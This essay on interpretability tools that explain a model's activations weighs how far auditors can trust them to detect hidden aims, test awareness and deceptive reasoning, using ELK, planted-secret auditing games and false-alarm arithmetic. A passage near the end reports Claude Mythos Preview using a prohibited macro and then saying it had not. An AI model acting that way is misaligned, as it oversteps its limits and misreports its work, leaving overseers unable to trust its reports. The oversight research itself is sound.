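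The oracle's answer is useful to the developer only if it comes from the loan model's state, because the developer could learn the rest from the application or a newspaper. To test this, the developer could train two copies of the loan model, one on documents that describe Norhaven as failing and one on documents that describe it as thriving, then give both the same application and ask the oracle the same question about each. If the answers differ, the difference must come from the loan models, because nothing else has changed. If the oracle reports trouble both times, the developer can delete the line about the applicant's hours and ask again. If the oracle still reports trouble, the answer probably comes from its own knowledge. Otherwise, the answer depended on the deleted line, although the loan model may have drawn the same conclusion from it.

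An easier check is to give an ordinary language model the application and the question, with no activations. If the ordinary model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's correct answers are not evidence that it read anything beyond the text.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, set out the theory behind this problem before activation oracles existed. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault with cameras. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still appears to be there. To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor may well have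 to represent the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the footage do not.

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People train the reporter on cases where they can work out the answer themselves, hoping to get a direct translator, which puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. They may instead get a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the footage. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a later call for solutions, describes the simulator as translating the observations correctly and then filling in everything else by human inference.

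| What happens | What the cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | Gone | Safe | Safe |

Both reporters score perfectly on the first two cases, so adding more cases like them cannot distinguish the reporters. Including the third case would be worse, because the person would label it wrongly and training would then penalise the translator for its correct answer.

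One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. The two copies of the loan model are based on the same idea. Training this way can reward false answers, because an answer can vary with the predictor's state without being true. The idea works better as a test, provided researchers know the right answer for each case in the pair.

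Activation oracles learn mostly from facts about texts, which people can check. An oracle could therefore do very well in training by recovering the text and judging it as a person would. But Christiano and colleagues were reasoning about the worst case, so we need experiments to find out which kind of reporter training produces in practice.

### Tests that need no activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether readers convey information available only from a model's internals. The researchers started with a task that earlier researchers had used to show that readers work. The target model processes a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the reader has to name the country's currency from the activations. Other questions are about the country a dish comes from, an athlete's sport or position,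 the company behind a product and the constellation a star belongs to.

The researchers compared a reader trained on LatentQA, the untrained Patchscopes method, and a baseline in which the same language model received only the text and the question.

| Average accuracy over six kinds of question | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reader trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
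| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The baseline matched or beat both methods, even though the scoring counted Patchscopes as correct if the answer appeared in any of its many outputs. Since a model can pass this test without activations, passing it cannot show that a reader got anything from them beyond the text. The result does not rule out that the readers used information stored in the target model.

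Li and colleagues then checked whether readers could be relying on text recovered from the activations. They trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to turn activations back into the words that produced them. Given all the activations from one layer, it recovered the prompts accurately. An ordinary Llama model that saw only the recovered prompts answered about 64 percent of the questions correctly, the same as the LatentQA reader. The Llama model did better than the reader on dishes and worse on athletes, so the two didn't make all the same mistakes. Still, recovering the prompt and answering from it would be enough to explain the reader's overall score.

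### People who do not exist

To rule out both recovered text and general knowledge, the researchers needed facts that only the target model had. They wrote biographies of invented people, giving each a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained target models on them. In one version of the data, the details fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name. In another, they shuffled the details among the people, and in the last, they made up both the names and the details.

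| Accuracy on country of origin | LatentQA reader | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 72% | 36% |
| Details shuffled | 3% | 2% |
| Names and details made up | 0% | 0% |

The 72 percent result does not show that the reader was reporting what the target model had learned, because the reader could guess the country from the name. The text-only model could do the same, and it probably scored lower partly because it gave long answers and only the first 20 tokens counted. When shuffling removed the link between name and country, the reader's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned, so the reader was mostly reporting what the name suggested.

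Both reading methods scored zero on all six kinds of detail about the made-up people, although the researchers had confirmed that the target model had learned those details. This test may be too hard, because even a faithful reader might struggle to name an invented food it had never seen. The shuffled data doesn't have this problem, because every country and food in it was real.

In two further experiments, the researchers trained the reader on facts about made-up people. When the target model had also learned those facts, the LatentQA reader got between 15 and 33 percent right, depending on the kind of detail. A simple probe did about as well, so the activations probably held some of the information. Then the researchers paired the trained reader with an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on those facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one got between 12 and 45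 percent. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, because each kind of detail had at most ten possible values. But the reader could have learned those values only in its own training, so its correct answers are not evidence about the target.

This is the best evidence that a reader can attribute its own knowledge to another model. In the loan example, an oracle with information about Norhaven could report that the loan model treated the firm as risky even if the loan model had never been exposed to the name.

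The experiments used models with about 8 billion weights and reading methods older than activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which had much broader training, did better on facts about fictional people but still missed most of them.

### What the released oracles miss

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the similarly titled LessWrong post, describes tests of the public oracles for the Qwen3 models. Many of the answers were too vague to be wrong. A judge model rated about half the answers to one set of 77 questions about reasoning problems as vague or generic. When the researchers asked the oracle for more detail, its answers often included made-up details. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, its answer mentioned arranging the letters of the word "BANANA".

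Arithmetic gave a clearer result. The target model had to answer immediately, and the oracle had to predict the number from activations taken before the answer. The oracle repeatedly predicted "10" and "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8,369.

Another test held the words constant and changed the model's situation, as in the vault example. The researchers gave the target model complete problems, such as one that states the length and width of a swimming pool, and versions with information missing. They looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the model wrote in both situations. If the oracle were reading the model's state, its answers should have differed between the two. The answers were the same in 53 of 54 cases, and the oracle never identified what was missing.

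The oracles did slightly better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to change course, typically just as it wrote "Wait". About 10 percent of their answers were both specific and correct. After the researchers removed cases where a language model could get the answer from the preceding text, about 5 percent were left. They then edited some of the reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, while the words the oracle read stayed the same. In one case, the model originally used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed to match, but "units digit" appeared just before the words it was reading. Every correct update in the experiment repeated a nearby keyword.

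One positive result is hard to explain by text inversion. The researchers added a direction representing pirates to the target model's activations, weakly enough that its writing hardly changed. A language model that read the writing did not detect the shift, but the oracle did. So an oracle can sometimes read something that is in the activations but not in the text, at least when researchers put it there. The paper recommends that all future evaluations include tasks that text inversion cannot solve and a run with no activations.

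### Attempts to repair the oracles

A follow-up project retrained the oracle for Qwen3-8B on questions about what the target model would write next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. This training comes closer to what an auditor wants, because the answers depend on what the target model goes on to do. The researchers also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and inserted them at twice the strength. The new oracle was much less vague, but it was only slightly more accurate and invented details only slightly less often.

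The project also found that some of the earlier failures were partly due to how the oracles were measured. The Qwen oracles tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a response was telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance. But 83 percent of the time, it gave "yes" a higher probability for a response that did this than for one that did not. The oracle therefore had information that its answers alone did not show.

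Another suggestion was to sample ten answers and trust an answer only when most of the samples agreed on it. On the Taboo secret words, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. At least 80 percent of the samples agreed on a fifth of the examples, and 94 percent of those answers were right. That would be useful in an audit, but agreement does not show where an answer came from. An oracle that had read about Norhaven in the news might well give the same answer all ten times.

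The oracle also explained changes of course better when it had more activations. With activations from the last 20 tokens, it did about as well as Qwen3-8B did from the full text, and with 50 it did better. Part of that gain may come from having more text to recover, but Qwen3-8B already had the full text, so the oracle's better result suggests that the activations contributed something besides the text.

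### Themes and details

NLAs get no question that could suggest an answer, but they still invent details. This is called confabulation, making a fluent claim that is false or unsupported by what the reader received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked Claude Opus 4.6's NLA explanations against the text and found that claims about themes (such as that a passage concerned the records of a Korean dynasty) were right more often than claims about names or quotations. The false claims were usually still related to the subject. For example, the NLA cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of that dynasty that the passage had not mentioned.

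The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the ten explanations repeated a claim. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and put little weight on single details.

These are sensible rules for forming hypotheses, but explanations of neighbouring activations are not independent evidence, because the activations have much in common and the same verbalizer reads them all. A verbalizer that associates Korean dynasties with that chronicle could make the same mistake at every token. Themes are also what text inversion recovers most easily. If ten explanations in a row mention late payments, the application probably does mention them, but the developer could have found that out by reading the application.

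Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose. They split each explanation into claims and measured the share that the source text contradicted or did not support. In their reruns of the standard method, that share ended at 78 to 84 percent. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, it ranged from 76 to 93 percent.

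The two findings may not conflict, because the models, judges and measures all differed. Lek and colleagues' measure is strict because it counts even claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. But Zhang and Turner also found that claims became less plausible over training.

In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, an explanation was wrong in nearly every detail but still informative. The text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, but gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A judge model given explanations from the released NLAs picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Explanations like these could help an auditor find the relevant passage, but their errors would make them a poor basis for a letter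 to an applicant.

### A richer reward

Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the standard reconstruction reward can fail to credit correct information. Suppose four activations are equally likely: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). An explanation that correctly limits the choice to the first two rules out half the possibilities. But if the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 does better, so the standard reward gives the explanation no credit.

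Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation:

*x = a·h + b·ε*

Here *h* is the activation, *ε* is random noise, and *a* and *b* set the mixture, with *a*² + *b*² = 1. The reconstructor uses the explanation to help remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy lies about midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The explanation lets the reconstructor rule out (0, 1) when it would otherwise have to hedge between the two. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes noise across a wide range of noise levels, so an explanation with only partial information now earns some reward.

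| Standard NLA → Flow-NLA | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Writing defects per explanation | Score for predicting whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 72% | 1.6 → 1.0 | 75 → 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% → 61% | 1.4 → 0.9 | 82 → 85 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% → 73% | 1.5 → 0.8 | 74 → 70 |

The explanations remained about as useful for identifying properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. For two of the three target models, they became slightly less useful for predicting the model's behaviour. Most of the claims were still unsupported, and Flow-NLA mostly kept confabulation from growing during training rather than removing it. The reward doesn't require claims to be true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still favour unsupported wording. They also caution that the runs differed in other ways,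 which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

### Rewarding claims that a judge can check

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had a judge model reward accurate statements late in training. For each explanation, they gave the judge the text before the activation and four continuations written by a language model.

Accuracy improved with only a small increase in vagueness, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale. Supervision throughout training had a much greater effect on style. For a notice about a Korean-language event that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The version supervised from the start gave a true but much less useful description of an "academic event" at what was "likely" a university.

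After the brief supervision, the NLA was worse at detecting concepts that were present in the activations but not in the text. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by adding a direction representing such a concept to Qwen3-8B's activations while the model read an unrelated web page. The NLA mentioned these concepts less often after supervision, as one would expect if the judge had taught the verbalizer to stay close to the text. Lek and colleagues had avoided supervision from the source text for a similar reason, arguing that it would bias explanations away from what the activation itself reveals. The bias can't have been overwhelming, because Bazzani and Mossing saw no meaningful decline on their other tests, which included the Taboo words.

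An auditor can't compare the methods directly, because the researchers used different models and measures. Supervision deals with false claims more directly, but it needs a judge that can see the text. Flow-NLA doesn't need a judge and seems less likely to turn the reader into a summariser, but it leaves far more false claims than an auditor would want.

Neither result shows that explanations became more accurate about the model's inner state. Lek and colleagues measured whether the text supported each claim. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge not to reward or penalize claims about the model's inner state. A reader that perfectly recovered and described the text would score very well on both measures while revealing nothing about the model.

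### Whether a model explains itself best

Researchers can also train a reader on answers from experiments on the target model instead of from a text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether a copy of the target model makes a better reader than a different model.

In one task, the reader predicted what the target would output if the researchers replaced some of the target's activations with activations from another sentence. For example, if the target processed "Paris is the capital of" with some activations from "Rome is the capital of", it might output "Italy". In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: A", and the reader predicted how the answer would change without the hint. The researchers ran each experiment to get the correct answers. With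 Qwen3-8B as the target, they compared two readers, a trained copy of Qwen and a trained Llama of similar size.

| Predictions that were entirely correct | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5% | 9% |

The copy did better on both tasks, but only after training. Results from a third task, describing which texts activate a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B, suggest why. The researchers scored each description by how well a simulator could use it to predict the direction's activity, much as OpenAI scored its neuron labels. On whole activations, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 50, Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 49, and Qwen3-8B scored 21. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 13, or 34 when the researchers first trained a mapping between the two models' activations.

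A close relative did as well as the copy, which suggests that the copy had no advantage from explaining itself. Having similar activations seems to matter more, as Li, Guo and colleagues suggest. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen is also likely to find the same questions hard and be misled by the same hints, so it can partly predict Qwen's answer by working out its own.

A copy of the target reads its activations well, but it also shares most of the target's knowledge, so its guesses about the target will often be right and therefore hard to spot. A reader from another model family would make such guesses easier to spot, but it may hardly be able to read the activations. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it answered only about 8 percent of the questions on topics such as currencies and athletes, while Llama answered 64 percent when reading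 its own activations.

Training on experiments at least rewards answers about what the target model does. Neither remedy for confabulation does this. A developer could run the loan model on thousands of edited applications and train a reader to predict which edits turn a refusal into an approval. Such a reader might be reliable for the kinds of edit it was trained on, but these results don't show that it would be right about others. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

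## When it is reasonable to rely on a tool nobody understands

An auditor cannot run an experiment on the target model to check every sentence an explanatory tool writes, and for some claims about motives, nobody knows what experiment to run. At some point the auditor has to either rely on the tool or ignore it. One simple argument implies that relying on it is never reasonable.

### The regress argument

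1. It is reasonable to rely on a model only if someone understands how it produces its outputs.
2. Nobody understands how the target model produces its outputs.
3. Nobody understands how the reader produces its explanations.

The model that explains the loan model is itself opaque, so it cannot give anyone grounds for trusting the loan model. A third model trained to explain the second would be opaque too, and so would a fourth. Nobody should therefore rely on the loan model's decisions or on the second model's explanations of them.

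Large language models are clearly opaque, so the argument against trusting them depends on the premise that trust requires understanding. That premise is implausible as a general rule. A radiologist may be very good at spotting tumours without being able to say how she does it, and a hospital can reasonably rely on her because her diagnoses are usually right.

But if the premise is false and a good record is enough, the developer could point to the loan model's own record, such as how many approved borrowers repaid, and do without a reader. That would be fine for some purposes, but repayment figures don't show why the model refused this applicant, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. A reader is worth having only if it has a good record on questions like these, which the target model's own record doesn't answer.

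### Reliability in place of understanding

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can trust computer simulations without fully understanding them. They call a process opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. Large simulations have far too many steps for anyone to check them all. They argue that belief in the results can still be justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true results.

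This idea is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but if a bad machine makes a good cup by luck, there is little reason to expect another.

In Goldman's theory, a belief can be justified even if the believer has no evidence that the process behind it is reliable. That would be little use to an auditor, who has to defend her conclusions to others. Durán and Formanek therefore add that anyone who calls a method reliable must give reasons. They call the result computational reliabilism, and Durán (2025) extended it to machine learning. The reasons can come from four sources, and readers currently have some support from each.

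| Source | For a simulation | For a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | The program solves its equations correctly, and the results match measurements | Planted-truth tests, but no measurements of a real model's motives |
| Robustness analysis | Models with different structures give the same result | Agreement between readers, which are often copies of the same target |
| History of successes and failures | Techniques that worked in earlier simulations | A short history, and only months for NLAs |
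| Expert knowledge | Experts choose the assumptions and judge the results | Researchers judge whether an explanation makes sense |

Durán and Formanek think expert knowledge alone is a weak reason to rely on a tool, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They put more weight on verification and validation, which tools that explain models are least able to provide for claims about a model's motives and beliefs.

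The regress can start again here, because the evidence of reliability may come from a process that is itself unreliable. For example, nobody should trust a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated if the program meant to place the first residents at random doesn't do so. Durán and Formanek accept that every process in the chain has to be reliable, and admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

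People can check some claims about a model by direct observation, without using another tool to interpret it. For example, researchers know which secret word they trained a model to hide, and a developer can see whether an edited application gets approved. For these claims, it does no harm that checking one tool with another would leave the second tool to be checked too. This is still a problem for claims about a model's aims, because nobody has yet found a way to check them by direct observation.

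### Galileo's telescope

Scientists have often relied on instruments before having a theory of how those instruments worked. Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610, a year before Johannes Kepler published an account of how a telescope's lenses form an image. But people could already test telescopes on Earth. Galileo had used one to show Venetian officials ships at sea well before the ships were visible to the naked eye.

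One critic, Martin Horky, accepted that the telescope worked very well on Earth but claimed that it gave false images of the sky. This was a reasonable worry, because an instrument can work in one setting and fail in another. Other astronomers resolved it when they used their own telescopes and found the same moons moving in regular orbits.

A planted-truth test checks a reader against a known answer, much as people checked early telescopes against distant ships. The aims of a commercial model can't be checked this way, and neither could the moons seen through those telescopes. But the telescope was easier to trust for two reasons. A reader can produce a plausible motive from general knowledge of language models rather than from the target model. A lens can distort an image, but it has no knowledge of astronomy from which to produce a plausible moon. Astronomers could also compare telescopes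 from different makers, whereas two readers of the same target model usually start as copies of it and may well make the same mistakes.

### Objections to judging by results

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people already judge machine learning by its results, usually without realising that they are adopting a theory of knowledge. The paper argues that this theory, reliabilism, is insufficient.

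Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Durán and Formanek started from, objects that a single error can be serious enough to destroy trust in a program, even if it barely changes the program's success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) illustrates the objection with a face-recognition program that almost always picks out the right suspect but then misidentifies an innocent person. Durán's reply is to find out whether the error was random. If the program makes the same serious error in two independent runs under similar conditions, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the program probably has a systematic fault.

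That advice is useful when someone already knows the output is wrong, but an auditor reading about a hidden motive usually doesn't know this. If the tool gives the same answer twice, the auditor can conclude that it was not a random slip, but it could still be a systematic mistake.

Durán also discusses a neural network that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. He argues that this accuracy was the wrong reason to call the network reliable, because it contained no model of what makes someone a criminal. Similarly, a high reconstruction score can be the wrong reason to trust an NLA.

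This partly agrees with critics who think that results alone cannot settle whether a tool is reliable. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) lists the indispensability of a tool's internal features as one of three major challenges to the theory. In the reconstruction test, for example, an auditor has to know that the reconstructor lacks the target model's later layers to see that the score cannot confirm a claim about what causes a decision. The auditor needs to know how the developer built and trained the reader, but not what the reader's weights do.

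Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, raise the further problem that people, rather than programs, form beliefs. In their example, a police officer is steering a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory when the screen shows "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer might take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person to form beliefs reliably and another unreliably. They conclude that reliability belongs to the tool and its user together, and that the higher the moral stakes, the more reliable the combination has to be.

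So a reader could be reliable enough for an engineer choosing which transcripts to examine, but not for a letter telling an applicant why she was refused a loan.

### Using a simpler model instead

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Zerilli reports her objection that explanations of a black box do not perfectly match the original model. An interpretable model avoids the regress because people can follow its calculation directly, without another tool to explain it.

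This is strong advice for the loan. Most of what matters in an application fits in a table of income, debts and payment dates. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports that simple models can perform as well as neural networks on some data of this kind. Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, a researcher at Microsoft, told the magazine that she largely agrees with people who want simple models in every high-stakes setting. Before asking a regulator to accept a language model and its reader, the developer should have to show that a short scoring formula does noticeably worse. With such a formula, the applicant's letter could state exactly how many points she lost for each late payment.

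The best reply to Rudin is that many tasks have no interpretable alternative. Nobody has a short formula that writes software or answers open-ended questions, and according to the same article, learning from text or images still requires deep networks. For these tasks, Rudin's advice amounts to keeping machine learning out of high-stakes work. A regulator might well choose that for credit decisions, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to audit Claude.

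Simple models don't guarantee good oversight. In a 2018 study of non-experts in machine learning, Vaughan found that transparency can make it harder to detect and correct a model's mistakes. The article suggests that too much information may overwhelm users.

Dingeto's RECAP method is a partial compromise. It trains a model to keep chosen facts readable in its activations, so an auditor can check those facts without trusting another model's written explanation. The model as a whole stays opaque.

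### Explanations that leave things out

Zerilli takes nearly the opposite view to Rudin. He argues that when a machine does a person's job, its explanations should normally have to meet the same standard as the person's. Suppose a city council bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains before the vote and publish the images, but residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded most members. A complete account would obscure the reasons people need to judge the decision.

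For Zerilli, a good explanation is short and lets people predict what the system will do with other inputs much better than chance. In a well-known example, an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. The explanation "it saw snow" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but anyone can tell from it that the classifier's reason was bad.

However, Zerilli is writing about classifiers trained on labelled examples, which he assumes have no deceptive or ulterior motives. In his own example, a parole officer may secretly stand to gain from a prisoner's release, in which case the officer's stated beliefs about reoffending will not explain the decision. When Claude Mythos Preview used a prohibited macro and wrote that it had not, the intention was unclear, but an auditor could not assume good faith. If a language model might have an undisclosed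 aim, a short and sensible explanation of its behaviour could leave that aim out.

Current readers also do poorly on Zerilli's requirement that explanations support predictions. In tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, neither activation oracles nor NLAs helped a strong language model predict which edits to a prompt would change the target's behaviour. Under Zerilli's argument, an explanation can be incomplete, but the applicant has no reason to accept one that doesn't help predict what the loan model would have done with a different application.

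### Confirming what a reader suggests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to form hypotheses and then confirming those hypotheses by other means, which makes it much less important to understand how NLAs work. Once an anonymous tip has led the police to a body, they don't need to know whether the tipster was trustworthy. Similarly, the faulty training examples behind Claude's Russian replies are evidence even if NLAs are unreliable. The main drawback is the time investigators spend on false leads.

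Šekrst and Geld think this advice is most sound in the cases where people least need it. Researchers can usually confirm a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour by altering activations or searching the training data. But developers mainly want these tools to detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested, hidden aims and strategic deception. Commercial models come with no known right answer for any of these, so a hypothesis about them could remain unconfirmed indefinitely.

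Their objection is partly right. Nobody can observe a model's aim, but an aim that matters should affect behaviour in some situation. Suppose the reader's text suggests that the loan model treats minority applicants more fairly when it detects a discrimination test. The auditor can hide the test among ordinary applications and compare the approval rates. If the gap between groups widens, she has found the problem, whether or not the model "believed" anything. A reader would be most valuable, and hardest to check, when an aim affects behaviour only in a situation the auditor hasn't thought of or cannot stage convincingly.

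### How far planted secrets can help

Planted-truth tests can partly fill this gap by showing how often a reader finds an aim known to be there. Psychologists have used a similar method on people. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and many participants gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell these explanations were wrong because they had a separate record of the choice.

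A good result on planted aims may not carry over to aims that arise in ordinary training. Planted aims usually come from narrow extra training, which can make them unusually easy to find. The researchers also know what they planted, and this can influence how they grade the answers and which layer they examine, as it did in the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5.

Bad results may be more informative than good ones. If planted aims are easier to find than natural ones, a tool that misses most planted aims will probably miss an even larger share of natural ones. NLA agents without training data won that game 12 to 15 percent of the time, which looks more like an upper limit than an estimate of how often they would find an aim that nobody planted.

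Better tests would plant hidden aims in some models through broad training, mix those models with ordinary ones, and keep the auditors from knowing which is which. The ordinary models matter as much as the altered ones, because a tool that reports a hidden aim in every model would find all the planted aims but be useless.

Šekrst and Geld also propose measuring how often a reader is wrong on claims that people can check, and assuming it is wrong at least that often on the rest. An auditor who applied this to Lek and colleagues' strict error rates for released NLAs, all above 75 percent, would presume that most statements about motives were false without other evidence. That seems a sensible default, although the error rate for motives could be lower, because a broad claim about a motive could be right more often than a claim about a name or a date.

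### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate reader can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1 percent of transcripts contain hidden reasoning, such as unwritten thoughts about how to please a grader, and the reader flags 60 percent of these and 4 percent of the others. The first two figures are invented, but the 4 percent matches the 2 flags in 50 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in ordinary coding transcripts.

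Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 contain hidden reasoning, and the reader flags 60 of them. It also flags 396 of the other 9,900. The probability that a flagged transcript contains hidden reasoning is therefore

60 / (60 + 396) ≈ 0.13, or 13 percent.

A flag raises the probability of hidden reasoning from 1 percent to 13 percent, which is enough to justify a closer look but not an accusation. For a transcript without a flag, the probability falls to 40 / 9,544, or about 0.4 percent. That figure is low mainly because hidden reasoning was rare to begin with, and the reader still missed 40 of the 100 cases.

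An auditor needs to know the false-alarm rate to interpret a flag, but a sample of 50 leaves that rate very uncertain. The chance that a flag indicates hidden reasoning would be 55 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, but only about 4 percent at a rate of 14 percent.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on which transcripts the auditor checks. If she runs the reader only on transcripts that already seem suspicious, and 20 percent of those contain hidden reasoning, a flagged transcript has a 79 percent chance of containing it. The reader is therefore much more useful for following up other evidence than for searching every transcript.

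### Two readers that agree

Suppose a second reader with the same error rates also flags the transcript. If the two readers' errors are independent, both flag 36 of the 100 transcripts with hidden reasoning and about 16 of the others, so the probability that this transcript contains hidden reasoning rises from 13 to 69 percent. If the second reader always gives the same answer as the first, the probability stays at 13 percent.

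Most real pairs would fall in between. Suppose the second reader repeats the first's answer in some fraction of cases, chosen at random, and answers independently in the rest.

| Second reader | Flagged by both, with hidden reasoning | Flagged by both, without | Probability after two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| Repeats the first in a tenth of cases | 38 | 54 | 42% |
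| Repeats the first in half of cases | 48 | 206 | 19% |
| Always repeats the first | 60 | 396 | 13% |
| Fully independent but less accurate | 18 | 40 | 31% |

Independent readers would rarely raise the same false alarm, so even a little copying greatly increases the number they share. If the second reader repeats the first in a tenth of cases, that number more than triples.

Readers copied from the same target model can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They share associations from their original training, and if they read the same activation, they get the same incomplete evidence. NLA verbalizers may also have learned to write from the same set of summaries written by Claude. Šekrst and Geld point out that the verbalizer also has whatever vocabulary the target model learned for describing itself. If the target model associates difficult coding tasks with graders, two verbalizers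 copied from it could both mention a grader when the model was not reasoning about one.

Durán and Formanek give an example of more useful agreement in their account of robustness analysis. Researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic, one representing individual people in Italy and the other representing populations connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second predicted that 5 to 10 percent more of the population would be infected. The agreement on timing is good evidence because the simulations worked very differently. But the researchers gave both the same starting conditions, so the agreement could not show that those conditions were right.

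### Independence against accuracy

Training a reader from another model family can provide a more independent check, but that reader may barely be able to interpret the target's activations. The last row of the table shows that such a reader can still be useful as a second check. It flags only 30 percent of the transcripts with hidden reasoning and 10 percent of the rest. On its own it would be poor, because a flagged transcript would have only a 3 percent chance of containing hidden reasoning. As a second check, it raises the probability to 31 percent, while a more accurate reader that copies half of the first one's answers raises it to only 19 percent.

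With the weaker reader, both readers flag only 18 of the 100 real cases instead of 48. Whether independence matters more than catching those extra cases depends on the purpose. An auditor about to make a public accusation needs to avoid false alarms, so she should prefer independence. A developer looking for anything that might be wrong should follow up every flag from either reader. A reader that flagged both kinds of transcript equally often would add nothing, however independent it was.

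Researchers can measure how independent two readers are by running both on several thousand transcripts they have good reason to think are ordinary. If each reader flags 4 percent, independent readers should both flag about 16 in 10,000. Readers that copy each other half the time would both flag about 208. A developer that cites agreement between its readers as evidence should also report how often both flag ordinary transcripts.

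The best second opinion often comes from a method that doesn't read the target model's activations. A linear probe works quite differently from a verbalizer, but it still uses the same activations, and it has to be refitted or corrected if the target model trains further. A search of the training data or a disguised test avoids the mistakes that come from reading activations. This is another reason to trust the account of the Russian replies more than a finding that rests on several explanations from one NLA.

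### What people do with explanations

All these calculations assume that people treat a reader's output as uncertain evidence. Harmanpreet Kaur, Vaughan and others found otherwise in an early study of interpretability tools, which MIT Technology Review described in 2020. They gave 11 AI professionals at Microsoft a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census and one of two popular kinds of tool that use charts to show what a model has learned.

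The tools sometimes helped participants spot missing data. More often, people trusted the charts too much or misread them, and some could not describe what the charts showed. The charts made participants more willing to deploy the model, even when they felt something was wrong. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the charts so that the explanations made no sense.

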